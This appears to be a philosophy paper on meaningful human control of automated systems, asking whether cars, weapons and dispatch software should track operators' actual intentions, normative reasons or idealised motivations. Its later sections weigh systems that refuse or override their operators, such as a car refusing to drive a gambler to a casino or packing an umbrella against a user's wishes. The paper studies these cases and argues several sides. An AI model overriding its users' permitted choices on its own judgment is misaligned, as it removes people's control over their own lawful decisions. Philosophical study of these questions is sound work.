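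Hypnosis, however, is a poor example for his purpose. Fischer says that a hypnotised person, like a brainwashed one, could be moderately responsive to reasons, and his theory excuses her because the mechanism behind her action is not her own. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, illustrate this with Mary, a firm supporter of abortion rights. A surgeon secretly implants preferences that make her oppose abortion. The new preferences respond to reasons, so she would change her mind if she recognised good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza say that her choice may well track reasons but is not hers, and that she isn't responsible for it until she takes responsibility for the new mechanism.

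The tracing condition takes over the role of ownership, so the hypnosis case is relevant to tracing but has little bearing on what a system should track. The addict case supports Veluwenkamp's argument better, because Fischer and Ravizza say that someone isn't responsible for acting on a genuinely irresistible urge if she isn't responsible for having it.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory also assumes less than Veluwenkamp's about what normative reasons are. Bratman had suggested that our judgements about manipulated people might depend on whether we think reasons rest on a person's contingent ends or hold independently of them. Fischer and Ravizza replied that they did not see why, and Fischer later wrote that it would count against a theory of responsibility if it depended on a particular view of reasons. So their theory supports tracking something that people can be mistaken about, but not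 Veluwenkamp's further view that normative reasons are facts whose force doesn't depend on anyone's motivations.

### Having a capacity and using it

Even if responsibility involves normative reasons, it may require only that a person be able to respond to them, not that they act on them. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* describes reasons-responsiveness as the capacity to respond to good reasons, which philosophers usually analyse by asking what the agent would do in a range of possible scenarios. A person can have this capacity without using it. The people we rightly blame could have responded to good reasons but did not, so a theory that required them to have responded would excuse every wrongdoer.

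Fischer and Ravizza hold that a capacity can be enough for moral responsibility even if the person would very rarely exercise it. The philosopher Alfred Mele presented them with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years and made him miss his daughter's wedding. Only something as frightening as a raging fire would have made him leave the house. Fischer and Ravizza answer that Fred's fear is strong but not irresistible, so he is morally responsible for staying at home, although they would not be inclined to blame him.

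The difference between capacity and conformity shows up in the logic. Let F and D keep their earlier meanings, with normative reasons as the target, and let M mean that the same kind of mechanism operates. Leaving out the clauses about recognition, weak reactivity requires only

◇(¬F ∧ M ∧ ¬D),

which says that there is some possible scenario in which the reasons do not favour the action, the same mechanism operates, and the agent refrains. The tracking condition requires

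¬F □→ ¬D.

The second formula implies that the system refrains from an action when the reasons in fact count against it. The first formula does not imply this, so an agent can satisfy it and still do the wrong thing today.

Veluwenkamp's summary of Fischer and Ravizza follows the weaker pattern, in which the mechanism must lead the agent to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on some reasons in some circumstances. But he concludes that a smart heating system should "co-vary" with its user's moral reasons, which is a demand for conformity. He could fairly answer that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven introduced this demand when they added Nozick's conditionals to Fischer and Ravizza's theory, and that he has changed only what the system must vary with. Still, replacing a person's intentions with her normative reasons makes the requirement much stronger, because the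 system then no longer lets her do wrong.

The weaker reading also doesn't require the device itself to track normative reasons, because on the 2018 account the mechanism includes both the device and the person. Suppose a commander can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and her drone accurately reports what it sees and carries out her decisions. If there were strong reason to hold fire, she would recognise it in an understandable range of cases and would sometimes hold fire because of it, and the drone would then hold fire too. She and the drone together are therefore moderately responsive to normative reasons, although the drone itself tracks only the facts and her intentions.

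If this is right, a device that follows actual intentions can meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirement, as long as someone who can respond to good reasons forms those intentions in time. Veluwenkamp's argument applies directly to the device only when no such person is available, for example because it works too fast for anyone to supervise.

A general capacity to recognise reasons may still not be enough for responsibility. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friends. He can recognise everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot recognise yours. His overall pattern of recognition seems to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza, yet he doesn't seem responsible for slapping you. Todd and Tognazzini propose also requiring that there be a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognises it.

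Machines can have the same kind of local blindness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that in the 2016 crash the system mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. A car could do very well on a broad test of recognising other vehicles and still be unable to recognise that truck. The extra requirement is therefore useful for designers, but it doesn't amount to conformity either. If Tony was able to recognise your pain as a reason but ignored it, he would be responsible for the slap.

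### Wolf's stronger requirement

Veluwenkamp says that Wolf and Dana Nelkin are much more explicit than Fischer and Ravizza about the role of normative reasons. Nelkin's *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility* (2011) ties responsibility to the ability to act for good reasons. On what Wolf calls the Reason View, a responsible person must be able "to do the right thing for the right reasons", which she explains as acting in accordance with "the True and the Good". Her view presupposes that some values are better than others by a standard that doesn't depend on the agent, so it can't be mistaken for a view about responsiveness to whatever motivates a person.

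Wolf also comes closer to making conformity an ideal. She describes a woman who sees a boy drowning and jumps in without deliberating. The woman understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she could not have done otherwise, but Wolf thinks she still deserves praise. Wolf holds someone who does wrong responsible only if she could have done the right thing. She sees no reason to want the ability to act against all the reasons there are.

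A defender of normative tracking can use this against the complaint that such a system would leave its operator no freedom to go wrong. If Wolf is right, that freedom is not worth having for its own sake. But the woman's own understanding makes it impossible for her to let the boy drown, whereas a car that tracks normative reasons could do the right thing against its operator's will. Fischer and Ravizza describe a similar rescue in which someone else has secretly put a device in the rescuer's brain and uses it to make her save the child. They judge that she would not be responsible for the rescue.

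They also reject Wolf's asymmetry between good and bad actions. In their counterexample, Joe pushes a child off a pier into violent surf. Another man, Max, has secretly installed a device in Joe's brain that would have forced him to do it if he had wavered. Joe doesn't waver, so the device never intervenes. He is to blame even though he could not have done otherwise. By the same reasoning, an override that would stop an operator from doing wrong need not reduce her responsibility for what she does while the override is inactive.

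Even on Wolf's view, responsibility requires having an ability, not using it. A thief who could see why he shouldn't steal, and could act on that, is responsible for stealing. Wolf requires more than Fischer and Ravizza do because the ability must extend to getting the right answer about what matters, but she doesn't require people, or by extension their machines, to get it right every time.

Wolf adds that reason does not always single out one right action. When it leaves several open, a system that tracks normative reasons needs another way to choose between them, and the operator's actual preference is the obvious candidate. A person's desires are also often part of what gives her reasons to act. Lucy has reason to drive home tonight partly because she wants to be there, so a car that tracked her normative reasons would still have to find out where she wanted to go.

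### How far tracking the facts already goes

Defenders of actual motivations can reply that the 2018 account already mostly solves the problem Veluwenkamp addresses, because it requires the system to track facts as well as people's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this dual tracking and give an example from the Falklands War. They say a British naval defence system classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because allies used that type, although Argentina had fired it. The commanders had reason to target enemy missiles, not just missiles with certain material features. Because the system didn't track whose missile it was, it also failed to track that reason.

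We can describe this failure using only the commanders' actual aim and a fact about the missile. The same is true of Alida's umbrella on a dry day and the driver heading for a closed road. If these were the only mistakes people made, engineers could leave the tracking condition as it is and build better sensors.

The reply is good, but it gives up part of the position it defends. A motivating reason consists of a belief and a desire, and dual tracking keeps the desire but replaces the false belief with the facts. The resulting system tracks what would serve the operator's ends, which is what some philosophers think normative reasons are. It no longer tracks her motivating reasons.

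Dual tracking also misses some factual mistakes. Suppose a man wants to ruin his neighbour because he wrongly believes the neighbour poisoned his dog. He doesn't want this as a means to anything else. An assistant with all the facts would know that the neighbour was innocent, but also that ruining him would satisfy the man's current desire. The facts would help it carry out the revenge, and dual tracking doesn't require it to remove the desire.

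Mistakes about what matters are harder still. The gambler may know the odds and the state of his savings, and Alida knew that the rain would soak the manuscript. Veluwenkamp warns that building systems that track the wrong kind of reasons is morally problematic, which is plausible in these cases. But the warning doesn't show that the systems are out of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good, so a system can be under control and still serve bad ends.

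They also say that their condition is not morally neutral, because someone has to decide which moral reasons are relevant in the circumstances. Veluwenkamp could object that, if moral standards determine which reasons are relevant, it is odd that they count a commander's wish to gain an advantage by an unlawful attack as a relevant moral reason.

His argument from responsibility is strongest when nobody can respond to the reasons that matter. Suppose John is asleep when his car reaches the wreck, and no law requires him to stop. The car has accurate information about the scene and about his plan, so it drives on. If John were awake, he could recognise the injured people as a reason to stop, but the car treats them only as obstacles. The mechanism that takes him past the wreck is therefore not receptive to that reason, and better sensors would not change that. The designers could build a car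 that responds to injured people as a reason to stop, or one that wakes John so that someone who can recognise the reason decides what to do.

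## How ideal motivations enter the debate

On Veluwenkamp's view, the injured people at the wreck give John a reason to stop whether or not he cares about them. Reasons internalists can't say whether he has a reason to stop until they know something about his motivations. Veluwenkamp's reply to them, in the third footnote of his paper, introduces ideal motivations into the debate about meaningful human control.

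### The argument of the footnote

In the footnote, Veluwenkamp raises an objection to internalism. Many people find it hard to accept that a thoroughly bad person has a reason to live better only if he already has some motivation to do good. Beliefs raise a similar difficulty, since a scientist should respond to the evidence whatever she would like to be true. Some internalists try to avoid these problems by holding that everyone would have the same motivations in some idealised condition. The bad person then has a reason to reform, because in that condition he would want to. Veluwenkamp attributes this position to Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith and says that it arguably solves the problem. He concedes that, on this version of internalism, a system should track ideal motivations, though still not actual ones.

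Internalists can also accept that the bad person has no reason to be moral and deny that this is a problem. Veluwenkamp doesn't argue against this reply. He says only that his paper has then made explicit an assumption about reasons that meaningful human control relies on.

The footnote omits a position between these two. An internalist could hold that motivations give reasons only after correction for error, and that people's corrected motivations still differ. Bernard Williams, whom the footnote cites as an internalist, held a view of this kind. If he was right, tracking actual intentions can be a mistake even though ideal agents need not share any motivations.

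### Petrol and gin

Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, starts from the simplest form of internalism, on which a person has a reason to do something if and only if it would serve one of her desires. He then imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. The man's desire and belief would explain why he drank it, but Williams resists concluding that he had a reason to, because he thinks that claims about reasons concern a person's rationality as well as the explanation of her actions.

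He therefore adds that a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if they are wrong to think that the action will help satisfy it. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on his false belief that it is gin. His desire for gin doesn't depend on a false belief, but drinking the petrol won't satisfy it. An automated bar that could detect petrol and tracked the man's reasons in this sense would refuse to mix the drink.

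The same condition deals with the man who wants to ruin his neighbour because he wrongly believes the neighbour poisoned his dog. Dual tracking leaves that desire in place because it combines a person's present desires with the facts. For Williams, the desire gives the man no reason to act, so an assistant that tracked his reasons would not help him take revenge.

People can also discover reasons by deliberating, and Williams counts many kinds of thinking as deliberation. Someone may work out how to fit two aims into one day, which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or what would make for an entertaining evening. She may also imagine an outcome more vividly and stop wanting it, or start wanting something new. Williams later says that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to it from her existing motivations.

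These motivations include loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, so Williams's account covers more of John's psychology than the proximity algorithm did. When no law required John to stop, the algorithm left out his belief that he ought to help because he had no plan to act on it. Williams thinks it plausible that someone who believes a consideration is a reason is thereby disposed to act on it. John therefore has an internal reason to stop, even if his wish to go home is stronger.

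Williams takes his example of someone without such a starting point from Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivations would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. If his family still say there is a reason for him to join, they are claiming what Williams calls an external reason.

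Williams argues that such claims are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. If the claim about Owen were true, he would have to be able to come to believe it by deliberating correctly, and that belief would give him a new motivation. But he has no existing motivation from which he could reach the new one by deliberating. If he had such a starting point, the family's claim would be about an internal reason.

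The same argument applies to a bad person who has no motivation from which he could reason his way to better conduct. Williams accepts that such a person has no reason to change, but we can still call him cruel, selfish or inconsiderate. Williams thinks we go wrong only when we add that the person is irrational, and he writes that the trouble with an egoistic person "is not characteristically irrationality".

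Williams also warns that we seldom know that a person lacks a motivation. When we tell a man who says he has no interest in his health that he has a reason to take his medicine, we may be assuming that at some level he wants to be well. This doesn't permit the designer of a medicine dispenser to override every refusal, because Williams's account requires that the man himself have that wish or be able to reach it through his own deliberation, not just that a sensible person would have it.

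Two features of Williams's account make it hard to use as a target for tracking. He sees no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and he regards this vagueness as a merit. A person can also have an internal reason to do something that she has stronger reasons not to do, but tracking requires knowing what her reasons favour on balance. Other internalists don't always settle this either. Sinclair (2017) reports that on strong versions of internalism, ideal deliberation must lead to the action or to an intention to perform it. On weaker versions, including Smith's, deliberation need only produce some desire to perform the action, which the person may not act on.

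### Does Korsgaard say that ideal motivations are shared?

Korsgaard's *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) is partly a reply to Williams. Russell sets out and criticises its argument in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*. Korsgaard agrees with internalists that reasons must be able to motivate people, but in her version, claims about practical reasons "must be capable of motivating rational persons". A reason can still be a reason for someone even if rage, grief or illness stops it from motivating her.

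This can happen even with reasons that come from a person's own ends. Korsgaard describes someone who fails to take an obvious and available means to something she wants, and calls this "true irrationality". On her reading, Hume's view doesn't allow for this, since he would have said that the person doesn't really want the end or wants something else more. An exhausted driver may want above all to get home alive, see that she should rest, and still keep driving. If Korsgaard is right, the fact that the driver kept going doesn't show that she wanted something else more.

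Korsgaard objects that Williams assumes a person's motivational set contains only ends and desires. It might also contain a capacity to respond to pure practical reason, that is, to reasons that don't depend on what anyone happens to want. If every rational being had this capacity, the bad person would have a starting point for deliberation that Williams overlooked.

This is weaker than what the footnote attributes to her. As Russell presents it, her claim is that pure practical reasons, if they exist, motivate people insofar as those people are rational. Her paper aims to show that doubts about whether reason can motivate us must rest on doubts about whether it can determine what we should do, but it doesn't remove the second kind of doubt. If reason supplies no ends of its own, fully rational people may share only a skill in pursuing their different ends. The 1986 paper therefore explains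 how shared ideal motivations could fit with internalism, but doesn't establish that there are any. Her later book *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) is better evidence for the attribution, because she argues in it that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity and, to be consistent, that of others.

Russell thinks that even the conditional claim leaves something unexplained. Korsgaard can say what went wrong when a reason fails to move someone, much as we can say that a log failed to catch fire because it was wet. But she doesn't explain how pure reason moves anyone when nothing interferes, beyond saying that this is what it is to be rational. Although a car can stop without its driver being moved to stop, this gap matters if the car is supposed to track what the driver would want under ideal conditions. There must then be some fact about what he would want, and Russell asks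 how reason alone could make him want anything.

### Smith on advice and convergence

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) supports the footnote much better. Smith argued that what we have reason to do depends on what we would desire if we were fully rational. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he explains that a fully rational person makes no errors about means and ends, and that what she wants for its own sake must be suitably general and form a coherent, unified set.

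There are two ways of using such a person as a guide. Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, calls them the example model and the advice model:

* On the example model, I have reason to do what my ideal self would want to do in his own, ideal circumstances.
* On the advice model, I have reason to do what my ideal self would want me to do in my actual circumstances.

The models disagree because the ideal self doesn't have the actual person's weaknesses. Lee Overton, reviewing Smith's argument, points out that the better self whose example we would follow does not share our current psychological state. Smith imagines someone who wants only pleasure and would get more of it in the long run from an apple than from chocolate, so his ideal self would eat the apple. But the actual man finds the chocolate so tempting that he could resist it only through painful self-control. If resisting would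 hurt enough, his ideal self would want him to eat the chocolate.

Smith prefers the advice model, and the case of an exhausted driver gives a further argument for it. Her ideal counterpart may be alert, and an alert driver can reasonably carry on for another hour. A car that followed the counterpart's example would therefore keep going with the exhausted driver at the wheel, while one that followed the counterpart's advice would try to get her to stop.

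Some critics doubt that the advice model is still a form of internalism, because the adviser might recommend something that could not motivate the person being advised. Tubert defends the model against this objection in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*. The adviser is a more rational version of the same person, and Tubert argues that the model depends so heavily on that person's psychology that it can account only for internal reasons.

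Neither model covers what the ideal operator would want the *system* to do, which a designer has to know. Hubin's *Converging on values* describes Smith's view as making a person's normative reasons depend on what a fully rational agent would desire about how the actual person behaves. John's ideal self might want John to stop and help, but not want the car to make him do it. He might think it important that John decide for himself, or distrust the car's ability to recognise an accident. So even a correct theory of how John's reasons depend on his ideal desires does not by itself tell the designer what his car should do.

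Smith originally disagreed with Williams about how much idealisation would change people. Williams allows people's ideal selves to want different things, depending on what the actual people first wanted. Smith objected that facts about such desires would be too arbitrary to justify anything. He held that our idea of a normative reason requires fully rational people to converge on the same desires, but accepted that they might not. In that case there would be no normative reasons, and a system meant to track them would have nothing to track.

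Smith requires convergence among all possible rational beings. If everyone who actually exists wanted only as much pleasure in the world as possible, they would agree, but Smith counts this as an accident because other possible people could have agreed on something else. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) argues that *The Moral Problem* justifies neither the claim that reasons require convergence nor Smith's confidence that rational people would converge.

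Smith now says his original argument for expecting convergence fails. He had thought that as people argued more carefully about what is desirable, their beliefs would converge and their desires would follow. His counterexample is a pair of excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's premises and finds grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To say which of them reasoned from bad premises, we would already have to know what is desirable, but convergence was supposed to be how we found that out.

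He has replaced the argument with one about what it is to be an agent:

1. Agents are things that form desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them, and they can be better or worse at this, much as parasites can be better or worse at living off their hosts.
2. An ideal agent does what she has most reason to do, and does so robustly, in a wide range of circumstances.
3. Her own later desires may conflict with her present ones, and other people may interfere with her.
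4. Her success is more robust if she and everyone else want all agents to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere when others do so.
5. Ideal agents therefore have these desires, and anyone who lacks them is open to rational criticism.

The last step is the most doubtful. A follower of Hume can agree that people get what they want more reliably among cooperative neighbours, but still deny that someone who doesn't care about cooperating is making an error in reasoning. Smith finds it paradoxical to say that ideal agents need certain desires and yet nobody can be criticised for lacking them. But an agent can benefit from a desire without being irrational to lack it, just as a timid person can benefit from courage.

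If the argument works, it gives Alida some reason to take the umbrella, although information and consistency alone gave her none. Her colleague wants her manuscript to survive, and an ideal Alida would want people to be able to get what they want without interference from her. On most questions of taste or ambition, though, the shared desires decide very little, and ideal agents could still differ. Smith's new account allows for this because it makes each person's reasons depend on the desires of her own ideal counterpart, and only some of those desires, such as the desire not to interfere, have to be common to all ideal agents.

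### Schroeder's internalism without ideal agents

The footnote also cites Mark Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), whose theory requires neither ideal agents nor convergence. Schroeder holds that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote an object of one of her desires. In his main example, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie, who loves dancing, to go, but not for Bradley, who hates it.

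Schroeder thinks that even a very bad person can have a reason to be moral. He argues that some facts are reasons for everyone because practically any desire is enough to explain why they are reasons. If another person's need for help is such a fact, then the bad person has a reason to help, whatever he wants. Schroeder also denies that a reason's weight depends on the strength of the desire behind it, so the bad person's lack of concern need not make this reason weak.

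This is a reply to the objection that the footnote does not consider. On this view, everyone has the moral reasons, even though people's desires differ and nobody has idealised them. But it relies on a very undemanding notion of promotion, on which an action promotes an end by making it somewhat more likely. Schroeder accepts that you have a reason to eat your car, because it contains iron, and says that we deny this only because the reason is so weak. The reply works only if helping a stranger promotes my desire for a new pair of shoes, and it is still hard to see how it does.

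Schroeder's theory also shows that internalism is compatible with the view that reasons are facts. The fact that there will be dancing is Ronnie's reason, and Ronnie's love of dancing explains why it is one. Smith, too, describes normative reasons as propositions whose truth would justify an action. Veluwenkamp contrasts internalism with "factualism", but Schroeder and Smith disagree with him about what makes a fact a reason, not about whether reasons are facts. A designer who accepted Schroeder's theory could therefore agree with Veluwenkamp that systems should track normative reasons. To identify those reasons, she would just have to find out what the operator desires.

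### Three things an operator's ideal motivations could be

Under these theories, "the operator's ideal motivations" can mean her own desires, corrected for missing information and inconsistency, or the motivations all rational agents would share. In a workplace, it could also mean the motivations her role requires, such as a nurse's concern for the patients on her ward.

Suppose an ambulance dispatcher uses software that assigns crews to calls. She believes a closed bridge is open, so she intends to send a crew by a route that will delay it. She also likes to keep one crew near her parents' house, knowing that other callers will wait longer. This preference fits well with everything else she wants.

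| What "ideal motivations" means | The closed bridge | The crew near her parents' house | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own desires, corrected for information and consistency | Corrected | Not corrected | Bad aims that survive full information |
| Motivations that all rational agents share | Corrected | Corrected, if there are such motivations and they rule it out | None that rational agents would agree is an error |
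| Motivations that her role requires | Corrected, if the role requires her to check the route | Corrected | Faults in the role itself |

Her role gives the clearest answer about the crew, because dispatchers have to send help according to need. But if the service's rules neglect a poor district, software that tracks the motivations of a model dispatcher will neglect it too. Private users often have no role that would help. Owning an umbrella, for example, doesn't require Alida to care about manuscripts.

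Role-based motivations also need not be hers in any sense Williams would recognise. Owen Wingrave's family could say that being a Wingrave is a role, and that an ideal Wingrave would want to be a soldier. The dispatcher differs from Owen because she presumably accepted her job and its duties. But if she has since stopped caring about them, the software is following the ambulance service's reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would put these at the distal end of their scale. Calling them the service's reasons would be clearer than calling them her ideal motivations.

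When does tracking ideal motivations lead to the same behaviour as tracking normative reasons? Let I mean that the operator's ideal motivations favour an action, and R that her normative reasons do. Suppose that a correct theory of reasons tells us that

□(I ↔ R),

where □ means "necessarily". On the standard logic of subjunctive conditionals, I □→ D then has the same truth value as R □→ D, and ¬I □→ ¬D has the same truth value as ¬R □→ ¬D. Any system that tracks one of the two also tracks the other.

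Smith's original theory implies an equivalence of this kind for the desires on which rational people converge. An account that defined reasons by each person's own corrected desires would imply it for those desires. Supporters of either theory could accept that systems should track normative reasons but would build different systems, because they disagree about what reasons the dispatcher has. The equivalence fails if the designer chooses an idealisation that does not match the true theory. For example, if Smith's original theory is right and the software tracks only the dispatcher's own corrected desires, it may keep the crew near her parents' house when she has most reason to move it.

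If reasons don't depend on desires, ideal motivations match them only to the extent that ideal people are moved by those reasons. Someone who holds this view can guarantee the match by defining an ideal person as one who responds to every reason. But then the designer has to know the reasons before she can work out what the ideal person wants, so she could build the system to track the reasons directly.

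### Why idealise?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a problem for internalists, who think that desires create reasons. If they say that only idealized desires do this, they have to explain why actual desires don't. We prefer a working watch to a faulty one because it more reliably indicates the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. Someone who thinks that reasons are independent of desires can similarly say that informed and careful people deserve more trust because they are better at detecting reasons. Enoch argues that internalists can't say this, because on their view there are no independent reasons to detect.

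The theorist could answer that without idealisation her theory gives the wrong result about the petrol. Enoch regards this answer as ad hoc because it explains why she would like to correct people's desires, but not why a theory based on desires should allow it.

An operator could raise the same problem about her machine by asking why it acted on a desire she would ideally have had and ignored the one she has. If the designer answers that the ideal desire was more likely to be right, he is relying on a standard other than her desires. If he answers that it was really hers, she can point out that she doesn't have it.

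Smith's recent argument suggests one reply. If certain desires are part of being a good agent, the standard for correcting us comes from something we already are. Enoch answers arguments of this type in a later paper, *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Someone can ask why she should care about being a good agent rather than a good example of something slightly different that lacks the inconvenient requirements. The dispatcher, for example, could say that she is already good enough at getting what she wants.

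David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) offers a better reply. A person favours an option based on some idea of what it is like, and that idea may be wrong. The man in Williams's story favours drinking gin, but he has not yet formed an attitude to the actual option, which is drinking petrol with tonic. Informing him is a way of finding out what he thinks of that option as it really is. On this view, we consult his informed desires for the same reason we consult his desires at all, and that reason does not require any value independent of them.

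Sobel's reply needs some restriction, because information can change what people want without improving their understanding of the option. A vivid description of digestion may put someone off her lunch, but it doesn't show that she was wrong about what the lunch would be like for her. A defender of the reply has to distinguish information that helps a person understand what she is choosing from information that only changes her mood.

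Even with that restriction, the reply justifies only some of the corrections that philosophers have proposed. It supports giving people accurate information and helping them imagine their options, which are the corrections in most of Williams's examples. It doesn't support the claim that informed people would all want the same things, or replacing an operator's desires with those her role calls for. If Alida mistakenly expects rain, an assistant can leave the umbrella at home because she would not want to carry it on a dry day. But if she fully understands what the rain will do to the manuscript and still doesn't care, Sobel's argument doesn't justify packing the umbrella.

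## When the operator wants something wrong or self-destructive

An assistant that packs an umbrella against Alida's wishes does her little harm, since she can take it out again. What the system tracks matters more when an operator wants to seriously harm others or herself and the system could refuse. Someone who thinks it should track actual motivations can say that a system that refuses its operator is no longer under her control. Someone who prefers normative reasons or ideal motivations has to explain why it is still under her control, or why the loss of control is acceptable.

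### The commander who breaks the law

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict. A commander knows this and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack that gains her a military advantage. They hold that the weapon satisfies both the tracking and tracing conditions. It does not respond to many morally important features of its surroundings, but it responds to the features she wants it to, and so serves her strategic goals. They add in a footnote that meaningful human control does not in itself safeguard against "evil human controllers".

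This verdict is what we would expect if control means getting a machine to do what one wants, as a burglar controls his crowbar. But it is hard to reconcile with their other claims about tracking. They hold that deciding which reasons are relevant takes a moral judgement. In another footnote, they call the account demanding because a system must respond to both the legal and the moral reasons that bear on what it is doing. The laws of armed conflict are surely relevant to an attack. If the weapon has to track them, it fails the tracking condition when it carries out an unlawful attack, whatever the commander wants.

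They could answer that the law is relevant to whether she should attack, while her own aims are relevant to whether she is in control. That is coherent, but it means her aims count because she is deploying the weapon, not because of any moral standard.

The answer also has the odd consequence that a commander could gain control of her weapon by ceasing to care about civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics that current robotic weapons probably cannot track the reasoning that international law requires, and that such a weapon would not be under meaningful human control if it could start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. Suppose two commanders have the same model of weapon. One wants to spare civilians, and the weapon is out of her control because it can't respond to that concern. The other doesn't care about civilians, so the weapon responds to everything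 she cares about and is under her control. This makes some sense, because a commander with cruder aims can manage with a cruder weapon, but the people who campaign for meaningful human control can hardly have intended it.

The subjunctive test makes even the second commander's control look limited. If she had wanted to spare the people in one particular building, would the weapon have spared them? Not if it had already launched and could not tell them from soldiers. She might not have launched it at all, so the attack as a whole varies with what she wants, but the individual strikes do not. Calvert and colleagues said that the lorry drivers who caught the right exit were merely lucky. By the same standard, the commander is lucky that the weapon never has to make a distinction she cares about. (Whether she is to blame for the attack is a separate matter.)

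Now suppose a better weapon can recognise civilians and will not fire on them. Veluwenkamp defines meaningful human control relative to a particular agent and a particular context. The commander does not control whether this weapon fires on civilians, because it would hold fire whatever she wanted. She may still control when it launches, where it goes and which lawful targets it attacks.

A speed limiter is a familiar limit of this kind. It stops a van from going faster than a set maximum, but we don't say that the driver has lost control of the van. She does need to know the limit so that she can plan for it. A weapon that blocked orders on grounds its commander could not foresee would be harder to control, even if blocking them was right every time.

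Who controls the refusal depends on what the weapon tracks. If it follows the laws of war as states have written them, those states control the refusal, much as the legislator controlled whether John's car stopped at the wreck. If it follows normative reasons, understood as facts, nobody's will determines whether it refuses, although the designers chose to make it work that way. If it follows the commander's ideal motivations, it carries out the will of someone who does not exist. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that people other than the operator, such as designers and legislators, can be in control, but these are all actual people, who can give an order or withdraw it.

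### A flower bed and a college fund

Few people would complain if a weapon refused to kill civilians, so this case favours systems that track something better than what their operators want. Kozlovski tests the idea on cars. A car that tracked only normative reasons might refuse to take part in a plan for revenge, such as driving over a neighbour's flower bed, and he finds the refusal entirely sensible. But he also imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. Kozlovski thinks the decision is terrible but doubts that the car should refuse. He concludes that we need a way to tell when a system may reject non-normative reasons.

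The table shows what each target implies for these cases, and for a fourth in which the gambler has no child and risks only his own savings. It assumes that none of the operators has a further plan that would stop them. "Ideal motivations" here means a person's own desires, corrected for missing information and poor reasoning. If all rational agents had the same ideal motivations, the last column would probably look more like the one before it.

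| What the operator wants | Actual motivations | Normative reasons | Ideal motivations |
|---|---|---|---|
| To carry out an unlawful attack | Attack | Refuse | Refuse, unless her aim survives correction |
| To drive over a neighbour's flower bed | Drive over it | Refuse | Refuse if the grudge rests on a mistake |
| To gamble away his child's college fund | Go to the casino | Refuse | Refuse if, thinking clearly, he would put the child first |
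| To gamble away his own savings | Go to the casino | Refuse, if he has most reason to stay at home | Refuse if, thinking clearly, he would rather keep the money |

None of the columns matches Kozlovski's intuitions. He wants the car to spare the flowers and is inclined to let it take the gambler to the casino. A car that tracks actual motivations does what both men ask, and one that tracks normative reasons refuses both. A car that tracks ideal motivations treats the two men differently, but it may refuse the gambler and obey the vindictive man. The vindictive man may have all the facts and hate his neighbour consistently, while many addicts would stop if they thought clearly about what they were losing.

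If we share Kozlovski's doubt about refusing the gambler, we can't explain it by saying that he harms only himself. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good is not a sufficient justification. By that standard, losing his own savings harms only the gambler, but losing the college fund harms others, as the flower bed case does. Mill discusses a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support or educate his family, and says society may justly punish him for breaking his duty to them, but not for the extravagance.

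The car's part in the harm may explain it better. In the revenge case the car itself flattens the flowers, whereas in the gambling case it takes a man to a place where he still has to change the money and place the bets, and could decide to go home instead. A bank that holds the fund for the child is better placed to stop him, and knows more about whose money it is. People also have an interest in being able to travel without explaining why. These considerations give other people, and the designers of their machines, reasons not to interfere, but they don't give him a good reason to gamble.

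This suggests how Veluwenkamp could answer the objection. Even if the gambler has most reason to stay at home, there may not be most reason for his car to keep him there, because his privacy, the value of running his own life and the risk of misjudging him are also normative reasons. A car that responded to all of them might drive him to the casino. Veluwenkamp asks only that systems track the *relevant* normative reasons, so he could also say that a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination are not relevant to the car. Both answers are plausible, but they change what the car should do from whatever its operator has most reason to do to what there is most reason for a car to do when its operator is making a mistake. Someone then has to decide how much his freedom to make mistakes weighs against the money he will lose.

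A different answer draws on Veluwenkamp's argument that addicts lack control because they cannot respond to their good reasons to stop. If the gambler is like this, he had no control over the trip, so a refusal takes none away. But the refusal doesn't give him control either, since the car would then be responding to reasons that he cannot act on. The argument also covers only people who cannot resist, and not a man who asks for the same ride simply because he enjoys roulette more than financial security.

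### What each target costs

A system that tracks actual motivations will help its operator do whatever wrong the operator intends. Its defender can reply that the same is true of most tools, and that we rely on the law to deter misuse. But automation can also remove people who might refuse to take part. A chauffeur might have declined to drive over the flowers, and a commander who plans an unlawful attack normally needs subordinates, who may refuse to carry it out. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime cannot plead that he was following orders if the order was manifestly unlawful. If drones that track only the commander's aims replace the soldiers, nobody remains who could refuse.

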